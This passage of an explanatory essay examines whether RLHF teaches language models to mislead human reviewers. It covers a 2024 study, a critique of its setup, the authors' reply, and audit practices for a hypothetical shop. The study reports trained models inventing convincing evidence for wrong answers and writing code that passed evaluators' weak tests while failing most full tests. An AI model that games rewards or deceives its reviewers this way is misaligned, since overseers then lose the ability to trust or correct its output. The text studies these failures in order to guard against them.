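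Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about training on real use. They argue that a model can cheat a simulated test without anyone noticing, but users who are trying to get work done will object. Each attempt to cheat therefore helps the company find a fault in its reward. This is plausible for code that fails as soon as someone runs it, but less convincing when users can't recognise the failure, as when a customer believes a false statement about the returns policy.

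### Does RLHF make errors harder to spot?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether training can weaken review. In the study, people judged a model's answers on two kinds of task, before and after reinforcement learning. In the first, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

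Thirty-five people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten university students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

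For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Their evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its problem's two easiest tests.

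| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

To make the comparison fair, these percentages cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Across all questions, people approved the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

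The evaluators spent at least as much time checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and averaged 558 seconds on the trained programming model's programs, compared with 540 before training. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

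Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. Their accuracy improved, and they misled people far less often. The problem therefore seemed to come from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

#### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the original study's experiment did not represent normal RLHF. When they ran the study's code, planning to build on it, the trained reading model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

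Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. They estimated, using GPT-4o's judgement, that this left 86 to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could only judge how convincing an argument sounded. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to persuade.

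They then fixed the reading experiment that used general preferences by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model that could fit it, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The repair doesn't show exactly what caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance. But they no longer saw the pattern they had set out to explain, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. Missing information clearly stopped the model from learning to answer correctly, but the older model or its instructions must also have contributed to the original pattern. The researchers didn't have the budget for the extra runs needed to separate the effects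 of the model and the instructions.

They repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they don't know how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less serious fault than in the reading task.

#### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong (2025), that the flaws in the reward were deliberate and meant to imitate real supervision, where people with little time can't check a long article against every answer. They stood by calling the deception unintended because, they said, they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They also noted that widely used training software shortens long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing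 power to avoid this.

The reply is right that real judges often lack information. The labellers at the refund desk, for example, have never seen the returns policy. But the reward model had much less information than a hurried person, since the study's evaluators had the passage in front of them. The original paper also didn't mention that the software cut the passages short, and readers reasonably took the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF.

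The human results still stand for these particular models. People approved more of the models' wrong answers after training, and nobody has shown otherwise. But the study does not show that RLHF usually has this effect, and the increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is a poor guide to what a well-run developer should expect. The programming result has fewer known faults, but its reward came from two automatic tests rather than human preferences.

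Training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward depends on a judge who can't check them, a narrower conclusion that fits both the original study and the critique. The shop would create those conditions if it rewarded the model for approvals by reviewers who see only the draft. Giving reviewers the order, the photograph and the policy would improve both their decisions and the training data.

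### Keeping approval and training apart

The shop can still learn from its reviewers, but it should keep the record of an approval separate from the training label. The approval record shows who allowed a reply to go out, and nobody should alter it later. A training label needs to be open to correction. Saunders and colleagues, for example, fixed the Blocker's examples in 20 minutes. Each label should also include the reason for the decision, the time spent, the evidence the reviewer opened and the rule used to select the draft for review. The shop can then exclude from the training data approvals that took three seconds and any wrong drafts it planted to test its reviewers.

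Independent audits can show whether approvals should count as successes. An auditor judges a random sample of approved drafts with full access to the evidence and more time than the first reviewer had, without seeing that reviewer's name or comments. In the example with 886 approvals, a sample of 300 would contain about seven wrong drafts. The sample also needs to include replies sent without review, or the audit will have the same gaps as the training data.

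The shop should compare these audits across model versions. If reviewers approve more drafts but auditors find just as many errors, the model has become better at getting approval but not at answering customers. To detect the feedback loop, Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show signs of tiredness. They have not tested this method.

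Finally, some reviewers' decisions should never be used as rewards. Because the model isn't directly trained to satisfy these reviewers, their catch rate is a fairer test of whether its errors are getting harder to see. However, the shop gives up some of its best corrections as training data. And if developers keep adjusting the model until these reviewers approve of it, their approval becomes another target, and the shop will need new reviewers or new test cases.
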